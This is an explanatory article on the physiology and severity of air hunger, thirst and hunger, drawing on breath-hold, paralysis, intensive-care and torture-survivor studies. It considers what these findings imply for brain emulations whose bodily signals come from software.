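# Air hunger, thirst and hunger in brain emulations with simulated bodies

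## What are air hunger, thirst and hunger, and what is a simulated body?

Air hunger is the unpleasant urge to breathe that grows during a long breath-hold. Like thirst and hunger, it arises when the brain detects that the body is short of something it needs to stay alive. None of the three depends on pain signals. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal workings. These feelings matter for emulations because an emulated brain would get its bodily signals from software, and badly made software could signal a lack that nothing relieves. Physiologists have studied all three closely in people and other animals. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so any statement about what an emulation would undergo is inferred from that research.

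Anyone can bring on air hunger by holding their breath. Elia and Lemaître (2025), in *The application of breath-holding in sports*, divide a breath-hold into two phases. During the "easy-going" phase, the person feels no immediate urge to breathe, but oxygen in the blood falls and carbon dioxide rises. Both changes strengthen the respiratory drive, the automatic command to breathe from the brainstem (the lowest part of the brain). The "struggle" phase begins with the first involuntary breathing movement. From then on, the length of the hold depends partly on how much discomfort the person can stand.

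People holding their breath normally give in to the urge to breathe well before they would pass out. Parkes (2005), in *Breath-holding and its breakpoint*, cites measurements from five people who held a full breath of ordinary air for as long as they could. By the end, their oxygen pressure had dropped from a normal value of about 100 mmHg to 62, and their carbon dioxide pressure had climbed to 54 mmHg. (Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood is written PaCO2 and is normally about 40 mmHg; experimenters usually estimate it from the last air of an exhalation.) Parkes quotes an estimate that adults lose consciousness when oxygen falls below about 27 mmHg or carbon dioxide reaches 90 to 120. Simple motor tasks or mental arithmetic lengthen a breath-hold by 13 to 19 percent. Parkes concludes that no simple explanation covers everything known about the breakpoint, the moment when people give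 in, and leaves air hunger out of the review because its exact relation to that moment is unclear. This evidence therefore doesn't establish that air hunger alone forces people to breathe again.

### A lack and an injury

Breathing, drinking and eating all serve homeostasis, the self-regulating process that keeps the body's internal environment stable. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, traces the idea from Claude Bernard's "milieu intérieur", his term for that environment, to Walter Cannon's work on how organisms keep it stable. Homeostasis depends on information about the body's internal state, which the nervous system senses through interoception. *The Coding Logic of Interoception* contrasts interoception with sight and hearing, each of which detects one kind of external stimulus. Interoception covers mechanical, chemical and thermal signals from parts of the body as different as blood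 vessels, bone and body fluids. Many of these signals reach the brainstem, and some go on to the insula, a folded region of cortex.

Pain usually starts with nociception, the detection and signalling of actual or threatened tissue damage. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* explains that a harmful stimulus activates thin nerve fibres that run to the spinal cord, where other cells can trigger a reflex such as pulling a limb away. Pain follows only if the signals continue to the brain and the brain produces an unpleasant experience. Nociception and pain can each occur without the other. A patient under general anesthesia may feel no pain even though their heart rate jumps at the surgeon's cut, and some stroke patients have pain without any nociception. The official definition of pain, from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), still links it to injury. It describes pain as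 an unpleasant experience "associated with, or resembling that associated with, actual or potential tissue damage".

Air hunger can occur without any injury. In *The affective dimension of laboratory dyspnea* (2008), researchers limited how much air twelve healthy volunteers could breathe and let their carbon dioxide rise. The volunteers found the air hunger intolerable when their carbon dioxide was less than 8 mmHg above its resting level. They were not short of oxygen, but they could not breathe enough to satisfy their respiratory drive. *Air Hunger* (2021), a review of research on the sensation, reports that the gas they breathed contained 30 percent oxygen, compared with 21 percent in ordinary air. Thirst and hunger also begin long before dehydration or starvation injures tissue.

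Clinicians use the term dyspnea for any breathing discomfort, so it is broader than air hunger. *Rethinking dyspnea in pulmonary rehabilitation* distinguishes at least three sensations of dyspnea. Air hunger accompanies insufficient ventilation and a rising chemical drive to breathe, the sense of effort accompanies hard work by the respiratory muscles, and chest tightness mostly accompanies narrowed airways. A patient who complains of "shortness of breath" may have any of these sensations.

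### Primordial emotions

The Australian physiologist Derek Denton grouped air hunger, thirst and hunger under the name "primordial emotions". Denton, McKinley and colleagues (2008), in *The role of primordial emotions in the evolutionary origin of consciousness*, define these as the subjective side of the inborn behavior patterns that maintain homeostasis. Each consists of a specific sensation, which becomes overpowering when severe, and a compelling intention to satisfy it by a particular act. Severe thirst, for example, makes an animal want to drink, and eating will not satisfy it. In suffocation, the two parts are the feeling of air hunger and the determination to fight for breath.

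In most cases, on this account, sensors inside the body set off a primordial emotion. Anger, fear and affection more often start with the eyes, ears and nose, and depend on how the animal perceives its situation. Denton and colleagues concede that any such classification is to some extent arbitrary, and their list is long. It takes in the need to urinate, the desire for sleep after severe deprivation, sexual arousal, the hunger for particular minerals, and also pain. "Primordial emotion" is thus a wider term than the three feelings at issue here, and it does not by itself separate a lack from an injury. Its usefulness lies in the second part of the definition. A thirsty animal has a sensation and is also under pressure to act, and the pressure stays on if the act is impossible. (Denton's further proposal, that consciousness first evolved in the form of these emotions, is a separate and more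 speculative claim.)

### Intensity and unpleasantness

A sensation can be strong without being very unpleasant. Pain researchers have long measured intensity and unpleasantness separately, and *The multiple dimensions of dyspnea* (2008) proposed doing the same for breathing discomfort. *The affective dimension of laboratory dyspnea* tested the distinction in twelve volunteers. In one task, the volunteers breathed as hard as they could against a resistance, at 15 times the work of resting breathing, with their carbon dioxide held at a normal level. In another, the researchers adjusted air hunger until the volunteers rated their breathing discomfort about the same as they had during the hard breathing. In a third, the researchers increased air hunger until it became intolerable. After each task, the volunteers rated how intense and how unpleasant the sensation was.

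The average ratio of unpleasantness to intensity was 0.64 for the hard work, 0.95 for the moderate air hunger and 1.09 for the intolerable air hunger. When asked which task they would rather repeat, all twelve participants chose the hard work. The group was small and the exposures were brief, but the unanimous choice agrees with the ratings. Moderate air hunger felt worse than maximal effort, and rating intensity alone would have hidden much of the difference.

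O'Donnell, Schwartzstein and colleagues (2013), in *Dyspnea affective response*, distinguish the immediate unpleasantness of a sensation from the anxiety, frustration or fear that it then provokes. They induced air hunger in healthy volunteers, aiming for discomfort at 90 percent of the scale, close to the limit of tolerance. The volunteers rated their anxiety at about 40 percent and their fear at only about 19 percent, probably because they knew they could stop at any moment. The sensation was still very unpleasant, so the unpleasantness of air hunger cannot be entirely fear of suffocating.

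### From need to relief

All three feelings fit one simple loop:

1. The body has a need. It is short of breath, water or food.
2. A deficit signal reaches the brain. This may be nerve or hormone activity that indicates a lack, or it may be the absence of a signal that normally indicates plenty. In hunger, for instance, the AgRP neurons become active; these are cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, that drive eating.
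3. The brain produces distress, which joins an unpleasant sensation to an urge to act.
4. The person or animal acts, by breathing, drinking or eating.
5. A relief signal, such as the stretch of the lungs, the movements of swallowing or a fall in the concentration of the blood, quiets the distress.

*Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body* proposes a similar sequence as a mark of any primary drive: deprivation, unpleasant tension, consumption and then a rapid drop in tension.

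Distress can ease while the body's need remains, although the two are closely linked in a healthy body. A thirsty person feels better almost as soon as they drink, but Denton and colleagues point out that much of the water will not enter the body's fluids for another 10 to 15 minutes. Air hunger can ease even as the need for air grows. *Air Hunger* reproduces a recording, published by Flume and colleagues in 1994, of a volunteer who held a breath to the limit and then took five breaths of a gas with only 8.2 percent oxygen and with 7.5 percent carbon dioxide. The mixture made the volunteer's blood gases worse, but the movement of the lungs eased the air hunger enough for the volunteer to hold a second breath.

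The body can also need air without the person feeling distress. *Failure to breathe persists without air hunger or alarm following amygdala seizures* describes three epilepsy patients who stopped breathing after researchers electrically stimulated the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in fear. Their breathing remained stopped after the stimulation ended. The patients did not notice or struggle, and they reported no urge to breathe.

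Homeostatic distress here means the suffering in air hunger, thirst or hunger, as distinct from the bodily lack that normally causes it. In the experiments just described, this distress depended on which signals the brain received and how it processed them. The body's chemical state affected the distress through those signals.

### Brain emulations and simulated bodies

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation from an emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever internal means. An emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could write convincingly in that person's style. If asked about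 a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

A language model can produce the sentence "I can't breathe" because its training text contained many like it, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to a respiratory drive. In a brain emulation, signals from the simulated body would pass through the emulated brainstem to higher brain regions and lead to the sentence, much as they do in a biological brain. This makes an emulation's complaint harder to dismiss as mimicry, but it does not settle whether the emulation feels anything.

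Emulation is also a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues compare models on criteria that include the accuracy of their wiring, the share of neurons and variety of cell types they include, and their treatment of neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits behave. They set a minimum for a model to count as an emulation, but add that meeting it does not make a model faithful. Most existing models still leave out neuromodulation, which is a serious gap for modelling hunger because hormones carry part of the deficit signal.

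A brain in a living body constantly receives interoceptive signals. An emulated brain has no lungs, blood or stomach, so those signals must come from somewhere else. Zanichelli and colleagues write that developers of an emulation have to translate the brain's activity into behavior and encode light, sound and body-wide chemical messengers, such as hormones, as inputs to the brain. Gizmodo, reporting on a talk about the ethics of emulation, remarked that any emulated brain will need an emulated body in a simulated environment.

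The simulated body is the software that does this job, supplying the emulated brain with bodily signals and carrying out the brain's commands. It could be a detailed figure with muscles, a gut and a circulation, or just a short list of numbers, including one for PaCO2 that rises whenever the emulated brainstem fails to trigger a breath. It need not contain any air, water or food. It can relieve a need only if its programmers have written every step from the need to its relief. If they omit an input, the brain may treat the missing signal as information about the body. For example, if a nerve that normally fires when the lungs fill stays silent, the brain may respond as if no breath had been taken.

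Proposals to spare emulations suffering have so far concentrated on pain. Anders Sandberg, who wrote a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation with Nick Bostrom, told Live Science for *Uploading the Mind* that researchers should assume emulated animals may be as sentient as real ones. He suggested giving them virtual painkillers or "leaving out pain systems from the simulations". Removing the pain systems would remove the signals of injury but leave the circuits that respond to a lack of breath, water or food, so an emulated brain without pain signals could still be short of breath, thirsty or hungry.

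## How bad is air hunger compared with pain, thirst and hunger?

If air hunger, thirst and hunger can be as bad as pain, removing an emulation's pain systems would spare it less suffering. The evidence supports counting severe air hunger, more than thirst or hunger, among the worst feelings a person can have, especially when the person cannot end it. It does not establish that air hunger is worse than severe pain, because researchers have rarely asked the same people to rate both. Thirst and hunger can also become very distressing, but much more slowly.

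### Laboratory ratings

The twelve volunteers in *The affective dimension of laboratory dyspnea*, an experiment by Robert Banzett and colleagues, preferred hard breathing to air hunger. In the hard breathing trials, the researchers kept raising the amount of air each volunteer had to move until the volunteer missed a target, and nobody signalled severe discomfort. The volunteers did not rate pain, thirst or hunger, so the experiment doesn't show how air hunger compares with them.

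Healthy people might react strongly to air hunger because it is new to them. To check this, O'Donnell and colleagues compared their 12 healthy volunteers with 13 patients who had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways that often makes people breathless. Everyone breathed slightly more air than they would need at rest while the researchers raised their carbon dioxide in steps. Participants continuously rated their discomfort on a scale from "no discomfort" to "stop now", and the researchers aimed for ratings of 60 percent of the scale in some trials and 90 percent in others.

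The patients and the healthy volunteers found air hunger of a given intensity about equally unpleasant. In the 90 percent trials, the patients' average anxiety was about 14 percentage points higher than the healthy volunteers', and their average fear about 12 points higher. But the groups were small and individuals varied widely, so these differences could be due to chance.

Ten of the patients also filled in the questionnaire at home after becoming breathless in daily life. They rated this breathlessness about as unpleasant as that in the moderate laboratory trials. In 48 percent of the 140 reports, the patient had cut an activity short or done it more gently to limit the breathlessness. So people with COPD give up some of what they want to do to avoid a feeling well below the laboratory maximum.

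Long practice does not seem to blunt air hunger either. Harvard Magazine's *Waiting to Inhale* describes how Banzett and Andrew Binks tested four elite free divers, including the holder of a breath-hold record of almost nine minutes. The divers felt air hunger at about the same time as other people, although the researchers had expected them to reach the threshold of discomfort much later. The divers may have learned to tolerate the sensation.

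### Air hunger that the person cannot end

Unlike laboratory volunteers, the patients studied by Sanderson, Campbell and Laverty at Queen's University in Ontario in the early 1960s could not stop whenever they liked. The researchers were developing an aversion therapy for alcoholism, which pairs alcohol with something unpleasant so that the patient comes to avoid it. Other clinics used drugs that cause vomiting, but according to Costello (1969), *An Evaluation of Aversion and LSD Therapy in the Treatment of Alcoholism*, the Ontario researchers thought nausea too mild. They chose succinylcholine, which briefly paralyses the muscles, including the breathing muscles, but leaves the patient conscious. As the paralysis took hold, a therapist held a bottle of the patient's favourite drink to his lips and put a few drops in his mouth.

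*Some Effects of Succinylcholine Chloride in Conscious Human Subjects* (Vandewater, Laverty and colleagues, 1963) describes how 14 men reacted to an injection of succinylcholine, which paralysed them and stopped their breathing. The researchers had warned the men that the experience would be highly stressful, but didn't tell them when the injection would come. Several men moved weakly, as if to pull a mask from their mouths, before they lay still. In the seven men with complete records, breathing began to return after 65 to 180 seconds, later than limb movement, and two of them needed help from a hand-operated respirator. When the researchers questioned the men about twenty minutes later, all of them stressed that being unable to breathe was extremely frightening. They said their difficulty in moving made it worse, and described a fear of dying.

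According to Costello's summary, Sanderson's first report covers 15 patients who stopped breathing for an average of 90 seconds. The two reports probably describe many of the same men. Ninety seconds is not much longer than the average adult can hold their breath, which is about a minute according to Harvard Magazine. Much of the men's terror may therefore have come from the paralysis, the surprise and the belief that they were dying, but nobody asked them to rate the air hunger separately.

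The method largely failed as a treatment. Costello reports a later trial by the same group in which 3 of 12 treated patients were completely abstinent after three months, compared with 3 of 15 who had the bottle without the drug and 6 of 15 who had the drug without the bottle. These differences could easily be due to chance. Another team's pilot study, *Aversion Conditioning Treatment of Alcoholism*, found the method no better than giving similar patients no special treatment. The failure doesn't mean that the experience was mild. Although many patients drank anyway, some who had received the drug felt breathless or anxious when they next encountered the drink.

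Patients on mechanical ventilators can also be short of breath with no way to correct it. Decavèle, Serresse and colleagues (2022), in *Involve me and I learn*, cite research in which up to half of critically ill ventilated patients reported dyspnea. In that research, those who reported it were more likely to have stress disorders after intensive care, though this does not establish that dyspnea caused the disorders. They also quote a young intensive care doctor who, after trying air hunger in their laboratory, said he would never again tell an agitated, breathless patient on a ventilator to calm down.

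The most direct comparison of suffocation with severe pain comes from torture survivors. In *Torture vs Other Cruel, Inhuman, and Degrading Treatment*, Başoğlu, Livanou and Crnobarić (2007) interviewed 279 survivors from the former Yugoslavia. Survivors rated the distress of each kind of ill-treatment they had been through, from a list of 46, on a scale of 0 (not at all distressing) to 4 (extremely distressing). They also rated their loss of control, with 4 meaning entirely helpless.

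| Ill-treatment | Survivors who reported it | Average distress | Average loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffocation or asphyxiation | 27 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Electric torture | 23 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Sham execution | 86 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Burning | 20 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Beating | 245 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Water deprivation | 166 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Food deprivation | 206 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Suffocation is among the worst tortures on this evidence, but the ratings don't show that it is worse than electric shocks or burning. Only 27 people rated it, the scale stops at 4, and the highest averages differ by only a tenth or two of a point. Rape had a slightly higher average, 3.9. Başoğlu and colleagues also classed suffocation among the tortures that involve physical pain, so its rating may not reflect air hunger alone. The gap between suffocation and deprivation of water or food is much larger, but it is also hard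 to interpret because being kept short of water could mean an afternoon or several days.

Başoğlu had earlier studied tortured prisoners in Turkey. According to BioEdge's *Torture does not work, says trauma expert*, he found that asphyxiation predicted symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder more strongly than any other form of torture, while electric torture, hanging by the wrists and beating the soles of the feet did not predict them. He never published these results, partly because colleagues and human rights organisations feared that they would show torturers which methods work best. The results concern lasting psychological harm, which may not match how bad each form of torture felt at the time.

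### Comparisons with pain

Experiments going back decades suggest that breathing discomfort can dull pain. *Interactions Between Dyspnea and the Brain Processing of Nociceptive Stimuli* (Dangers, Laviolette and colleagues, 2015) describes one in which raised carbon dioxide made people less sensitive to painful heat but did not change their response to electrical or mechanical pain.

Dangers and colleagues looked for the effect in the brain. They fired brief laser pulses at the hands of 12 healthy volunteers, strong enough to burn or sting, and recorded the brain's electrical response from the scalp. The volunteers first breathed freely, then let a ventilator breathe for them at their resting rate. The researchers then added carbon dioxide to the gas and kept the ventilator from supplying the extra air the volunteers needed. The volunteers rated their discomfort at 63 percent of the scale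 on average and described it mainly as air hunger.

The ventilator alone reduced the main response to the laser by about 24 percent, and air hunger reduced it by roughly another 23 percent. Responses to harmless electrical pulses at the wrist did not change, so a general dulling of the senses probably doesn't explain the reductions.

The researchers did not ask the volunteers to rate the pain during the experiment, to avoid overloading them. The size of the laser response usually rises and falls with reported pain, but it also depends heavily on attention, and people struggling for air may pay less attention to their hands. The conditions always came in the same order, so the responses may have weakened simply because the volunteers got used to the pulses. The experiment also had no period of high carbon dioxide with free breathing, which would have helped to separate the effect of the gas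 from that of air hunger. The result suggests that air hunger can compete with pain for the brain's resources. It does not show which is worse, since strong air hunger could weaken the response to a brief sting and still be less bad than a broken leg.

One comparison of remembered experiences suggests that pain is worse than air hunger. Decavèle and colleagues taught a course on dyspnea (breathlessness) to 55 emergency medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) in Paris, and began by asking them about their own past experiences of pain and breathlessness. Forty-seven described a past pain, most often a broken bone, and their median rating of its intensity was 8 out of 10. Seventeen described frightening breathlessness that they could not control, and their median rating was 6.

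This result counts against the claim that breathlessness is always worse than pain. But 11 of the 17 were remembering asthma attacks, which can involve chest tightness and effort as well as air hunger, and only three were remembering a fear of drowning. Banzett's experiment also found that air hunger is unusually unpleasant for its intensity, so comparing only the residents' intensity ratings may understate how bad it was.

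### Thirst and hunger

Intensive care patients report thirst more often than shortness of breath. In a study at Mount Sinai hospital in New York, reported in Relias Media's *Pain in the ICU*, 71 percent of the patients who could answer had moderate or severe thirst, 56 percent pain, 55 percent hunger and 34 percent shortness of breath. *Thirst in ICU Patients*, a review that pools 11 studies, puts the prevalence of thirst at 66 percent overall and 77 percent among ventilated patients.

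These numbers measure how common each symptom is, which depends partly on what hospitals treat first. Staff act at once when a patient cannot breathe, but they may have medical reasons to withhold drinks for days. Thirst may therefore cause more total suffering than air hunger in intensive care, even if an hour of severe air hunger is worse than an hour of thirst.

Some patients remember thirst as overwhelming. One person interviewed for *Patients' and Relatives' Experiences of Delirium in the Intensive Care Unit* recalled being so thirsty that suffocating or vomiting no longer seemed to matter. Another calmed down after a single ice cube. These memories come from a confused and frightening time, so they are poor evidence for a ranking, but they suggest that thirst can override other concerns, including breathing.

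Hunger has the lowest distress rating in the table above, but a few days without enough food is a weak test of how bad hunger can get. In the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944 and 1945, the physiologist Ancel Keys kept 36 healthy men on roughly half their usual food for 24 weeks. They lost about a quarter of their body weight, and many became irritable, depressed and preoccupied with food. The experiment is strong evidence that prolonged hunger can dominate a person's mental life, but it can't be used to compare hunger with air hunger moment by moment.

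Air hunger, thirst and hunger may differ most in how quickly they develop and how long they last. Air hunger can go from nothing to intolerable during one breath-hold, and it fades within a few breaths once air is available. Thirst normally builds over hours or days, and the distress of starvation over weeks. A month of hunger could therefore involve more total suffering than a minute of air hunger, even if that minute is far worse than any minute of the month.

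A living body also limits how long the most extreme air hunger can last, because someone with no air soon breathes again, passes out or dies. (Patients with lung disease can have milder air hunger for years.) A simulated body would have this limit only if its programmers included it. Without it, an emulation might remain at an intensity that people experience for a minute or two at most. This is an inference from the physiology, and nobody has observed it.

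### Why the ratings are hard to compare

The top of the scale means something different in almost every study. O'Donnell and colleagues used "stop now" for discomfort during the test, "unbearable" for unpleasantness afterwards and "as intense as I can imagine" for air hunger itself. In the breath-hold recording by Flume and colleagues that *Air Hunger* reproduces, the top of the scale was the feeling at the end of a maximal breath-hold, which most people could reach at home. A score of 90 percent on one of these scales therefore can't be compared directly with an 8 out of 10 for a broken bone.

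People also tend to give similar scores to several sensations when they rate them together. In O'Donnell's 90 percent trials, participants scored air hunger at 83 percent and breathing effort at 86 percent. But when they had to pick the best description, 65 percent chose air hunger and 22 percent chose effort.

Ethical limits keep researchers from measuring the worst cases. *Air Hunger* describes a study in which the researchers promised to reduce the carbon dioxide as soon as a volunteer pressed the button for "intolerable". Volunteers could also take out the mouthpiece and get immediate relief. "Intolerable" in such a study means the point at which a person who is free to stop does so. The alcoholism patients and the torture survivors went past that point, but none of them gave a rating while it was happening. Başoğlu's survivors gave their ratings an average of about eight years after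 they were last tortured, and memory could have made those ratings too high or too low.

Fear is the hardest thing to separate from the sensation of air hunger. In *Heightened affective response to perturbation of respiratory but not pain signals*, people with eating, mood or anxiety disorders reported more stress and more fear of suffocation during a breath-hold than healthy people, but rated its unpleasantness about the same. This suggests fear can increase without making the sensation worse. However, *The effect of unpredictability on the perception of breathlessness*, a review of laboratory studies, cites experiments in which people more prone to anxiety or low mood found breathlessness more unpleasant.

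Air hunger is probably also more frightening when people don't know when it will end. One of O'Donnell's participants rated the unpleasantness at 75 percent and the anxiety at 50 percent, then said the same breathing at home would be more frightening, "not knowing how long it will last". Laboratory ratings therefore probably understate the fear of a person, or of an emulation capable of fear, who cannot tell whether relief is coming.

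## How do the body and brain produce air hunger?

Air hunger arises when the brainstem commands more breathing than the lungs achieve. Chemical sensors detect rising carbon dioxide or falling oxygen and strengthen the respiratory drive. A copy of the brainstem's command then probably travels up to higher brain regions and gives rise to the urge to breathe. When the lungs expand, nerves in their walls send signals that quiet the urge. A simplified rule fits most of the evidence:

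*air hunger = respiratory drive − relief from the breathing achieved*

There is no air hunger if the relief is at least as large as the drive to breathe. Parshall, Schwartzstein and colleagues (2012), in *An Official American Thoracic Society Statement*, similarly describe air hunger as the perception that breathing does not match the drive to breathe. They list six technical names researchers have given this mismatch and think none fully captures it.

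The evidence for the drive and the relief is strong. It is harder to prove that the command is copied, and a few experiments from the 1960s don't fit the rule.

### Sensors and rhythm

Sensors in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, respond to carbon dioxide. The carotid bodies, two organs each about the size of a grain of rice, sit in the neck where the main arteries to the head divide. Blood reaches them a few seconds after it leaves the lungs (Bailey, Macefield and Poole, 2025, *Physiology of nitrogen*). When the blood's oxygen is low, the carotid bodies send signals along a nerve to the medulla. From there the signals pass to the preBötzinger and Bötzinger nuclei, cell groups that drive the muscles for breathing in and out. Carbon dioxide normally influences breathing more than oxygen does, but the carotid bodies have a very strong effect once the oxygen pressure in arterial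 blood falls below about 60 mmHg.

People who hold their breath do not give in at a fixed level of oxygen or carbon dioxide. Parkes cites five people who first breathed pure oxygen and gave in while their oxygen pressure was still about 553 mmHg, more than five times normal. People who started short of oxygen held on until their oxygen pressure had dropped to between 24 and 43 mmHg. After overbreathing, which lowers carbon dioxide, average carbon dioxide at the breakpoint (the moment people give in) was 48 mmHg in one experiment and 71 mmHg in another. These results rule out a simple trigger at a set blood level of either gas, although the breakpoint is only a rough guide to air hunger.

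Parkes disagrees with Bailey and colleagues about how much the carotid bodies matter. Both rely on research with patients whose carotid bodies had been surgically removed. Bailey and colleagues write that such patients can hold their breath for much longer, which they take as evidence that the carotid bodies contribute to breathlessness. Parkes points out that in ordinary air, five of these patients held their breath 54 percent longer than other people, but hardly any longer after breathing pure oxygen, and that they still started breathing again before losing consciousness. Both readings can be right, because the carotid bodies supply part of the drive to breathe, mainly when oxygen is low, and the rest comes from elsewhere.

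The brainstem turns these signals into a rhythm of commands to breathe, and the rhythm seems to continue even while a person holds their breath. In 1963 the physiologist Emilio Agostoni used thin swallowed tubes to record the activity of the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, while three volunteers held their breath. The diaphragm showed no rhythmic activity at first, but later it began to contract at about the rate of normal breathing, and the contractions grew stronger and more frequent towards the breakpoint.

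Agostoni's recordings did not show whether the rhythm had stopped and restarted or continued throughout. Parkes and colleagues looked for it in the heartbeat, which speeds up slightly with each breath in, mostly because of the brainstem rhythm. Ten volunteers breathed oxygen beforehand so that they could hold their breath for several minutes. Their heartbeats kept this pattern from the start of the breath-hold. Parkes concludes that people cannot voluntarily stop the rhythm, and that holding the breath only keeps it from moving the chest. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can record the relevant nerve cells in a healthy person. If Parkes is right, an emulated brainstem that reproduced the rhythm would presumably keep sending signals to breathe even if the simulated body had no lungs.

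### The copy of the command

Motor regions of the brain can send a copy of their commands, called corollary discharge, to regions involved in perception. Breathing is unusual because it has two sources of command. The brainstem runs it automatically, and the cortex can take over when a person decides to breathe deeply or to stop. Parshall and colleagues think that a copy of the brainstem's command produces air hunger when breathing falls short of that command, while a copy of the cortex's command mostly produces a sense of effort.

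*Air Hunger* describes a 2000 experiment in which Shakeeb Moosavi and colleagues separated air hunger from the effort of breathing. Volunteers breathed about 30 litres a minute while a drug partly paralysed them, cutting their grip strength by 60 percent. When they breathed this much on purpose, with their carbon dioxide at a normal level, they reported more effort as their muscles weakened, but no air hunger. When raised carbon dioxide drove them to breathe the same amount, air hunger rose along with effort.

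The result fits corollary discharge, but carbon dioxide was higher in the second condition, so the chemical sensors might instead have signalled the higher brain regions without going through the brainstem's breathing command.

*Hypoxic and hypercapnic drives to breathe generate equivalent levels of air hunger* (Moosavi, Golestanian and colleagues, 2003) provides evidence against a direct route from the sensors to the higher brain. The experiment compared low oxygen at normal carbon dioxide with high carbon dioxide at raised oxygen, both while volunteers breathed freely and while a ventilator fixed their breathing. Free breathing showed how strongly each stimulus drove respiration, and fixed breathing showed how much air hunger it caused when the volunteers couldn't respond. The two stimuli caused equal air hunger when they produced equal drive. There would be no particular reason to expect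 this match if each kind of sensor had its own connection to the higher brain.

The timing of air hunger also supports this. When researchers suddenly lower someone's oxygen, breathing first increases and then partly subsides. *Air Hunger* reproduces data in which air hunger followed the same course, even though a ventilator kept the volunteers' breathing constant.

Recordings from animals suggest how the copy might travel. In 1992 Zibin Chen and colleagues recorded from paralysed cats whose cortex they had removed. They paused the ventilator, and as carbon dioxide built up, the brainstem's output to the breathing muscles increased. Some cells in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, stayed fairly quiet at first, then their activity rose steeply about halfway through the pause. Air hunger rises in a similar way when a person starts a breath-hold with low carbon dioxide. The recordings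 identify only a possible pathway, because a cat without a cortex cannot show what a person would feel.

More recent work in mice has traced some of the circuits that link breathing to alertness. In 2017 Kevin Yackle and colleagues destroyed a small group of cells in the preBötzinger complex that connect to the locus coeruleus, a brainstem centre involved in arousal and panic. The mice breathed normally but were unusually calm. That year Satvinder Kaur and colleagues temporarily silenced certain cells in the parabrachial nucleus, also in the brainstem. Sleeping mice then failed to wake when carbon dioxide rose, although a tone or a shake still woke them. Part of the brain's response to suffocation can therefore be switched off without stopping breathing or the general ability to wake.

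Neither experiment measured air hunger, and *Air Hunger* notes that researchers have no accepted way to measure it in animals. The closest alternative is to test what an animal will give up to avoid it. In a 2007 study by Lee Niel and Daniel Weary, rats left a chamber containing a food reward when the carbon dioxide rose above about 10 percent. The rats could breathe freely, which should have eased any air hunger they had. They may also have been avoiding some other effect of the gas.

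### Air hunger in paralysed people

Raised carbon dioxide can cause air hunger even in people who can hardly use their breathing muscles. Robert Banzett and colleagues found this in 1989 in quadriplegic patients who depended on ventilators and whose spinal injuries had cut off nearly all movement and sensation below the neck. They were testing a view that many physiologists held until the late 1980s, that breathlessness arises when the brain detects that the breathing muscles are working hard and achieving too little.

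A year later the same group removed muscle activity. In *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990) completely paralysed four healthy, awake, unsedated volunteers. A ventilator gave them breaths of constant size and rate, with plenty of oxygen, while the researchers changed the carbon dioxide without telling them. The volunteers rated their discomfort every 45 seconds. With carbon dioxide at a median of 35 mmHg they felt little or no air hunger, and at 44 mmHg all four reported severe air hunger. They had given the same ratings at essentially the same levels before paralysis. Afterwards they said that the feeling was like holding one's breath and that paralysis had not fundamentally changed it.

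Gandevia, Killian and colleagues (1993), an independent team in Australia, repeated the test in *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans*. They paralysed three people and let carbon dioxide build up in several ways. An inflated cuff kept the drug out of one arm for the first 20 to 30 minutes, so the subjects could signal with their fingers. Breathlessness became severe at about the same carbon dioxide levels as before paralysis. When the researchers stopped the ventilator, the subjects asked for air after an average of 78 seconds, compared with 79 seconds when they held their breath normally.

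Only seven people took part in the two studies, and several were physiologists who knew why the result mattered. But the volunteers served as their own controls, the effect was large, and two laboratories found it. Disconnecting an emulated brain from its simulated muscles would probably not prevent air hunger either. This is an inference from a similar case, since the paralysed volunteers' brains sent out commands to breathe and no muscle responded.

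### The conflicting results of the 1960s

Earlier experiments had found the opposite. Between 1966 and 1969, Moran Campbell and colleagues paralysed two people with curare, ventilated them with 63 percent oxygen, and then switched the ventilator off. Each could still use one arm to ask for air. They went without breathing for at least three times as long as in an ordinary breath-hold, until the experimenters stepped in after about four minutes. Their carbon dioxide reached as high as 72 mmHg. When they could speak again, they said they had felt no suffocation or discomfort.

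Mark Noble and colleagues used local anesthetic to numb the phrenic nerves, which control the diaphragm, in three people. They could then hold their breath roughly twice as long, and the sensation grew weaker or changed. Abe Guz and colleagues numbed the vagus and glossopharyngeal nerves, which carry signals from the lungs, the carotid bodies and other organs. Three volunteers then held their breath about three times as long, with less distress.

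Based on these results, Parkes suggests that the diaphragm causes much of the discomfort. During a breath-hold it may stay slightly tense, tire, and send signals that make the person uncomfortable. Relaxing or paralysing the muscle would then bring relief. Parkes also questions how far the later studies refute this. The tube in the Australian subjects' airways may have added to their discomfort, and their carbon dioxide was only about 43 mmHg when they asked for air. Banzett's team changed carbon dioxide in steps and kept the ventilator running, unlike in a breath-hold. Parkes thinks their study shows that air hunger does not require the diaphragm to contract, but that chemical sensors in the muscle could still play a part.

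That last possibility doesn't fit easily with the quadriplegic patients, who had little sensation from the chest and still became air hungry. The nerve blocks are also hard to interpret because numbing the glossopharyngeal nerves blocks signals from the carotid bodies too, although Parkes argues that this would matter little because the volunteers had mostly breathed pure oxygen. Campbell's subjects described their feelings only afterwards, whereas Banzett's volunteers gave ratings throughout. None of this explains why two people could go without air for four minutes and feel nothing unpleasant, and Parkes says the two curare experiments probably can't be reconciled.

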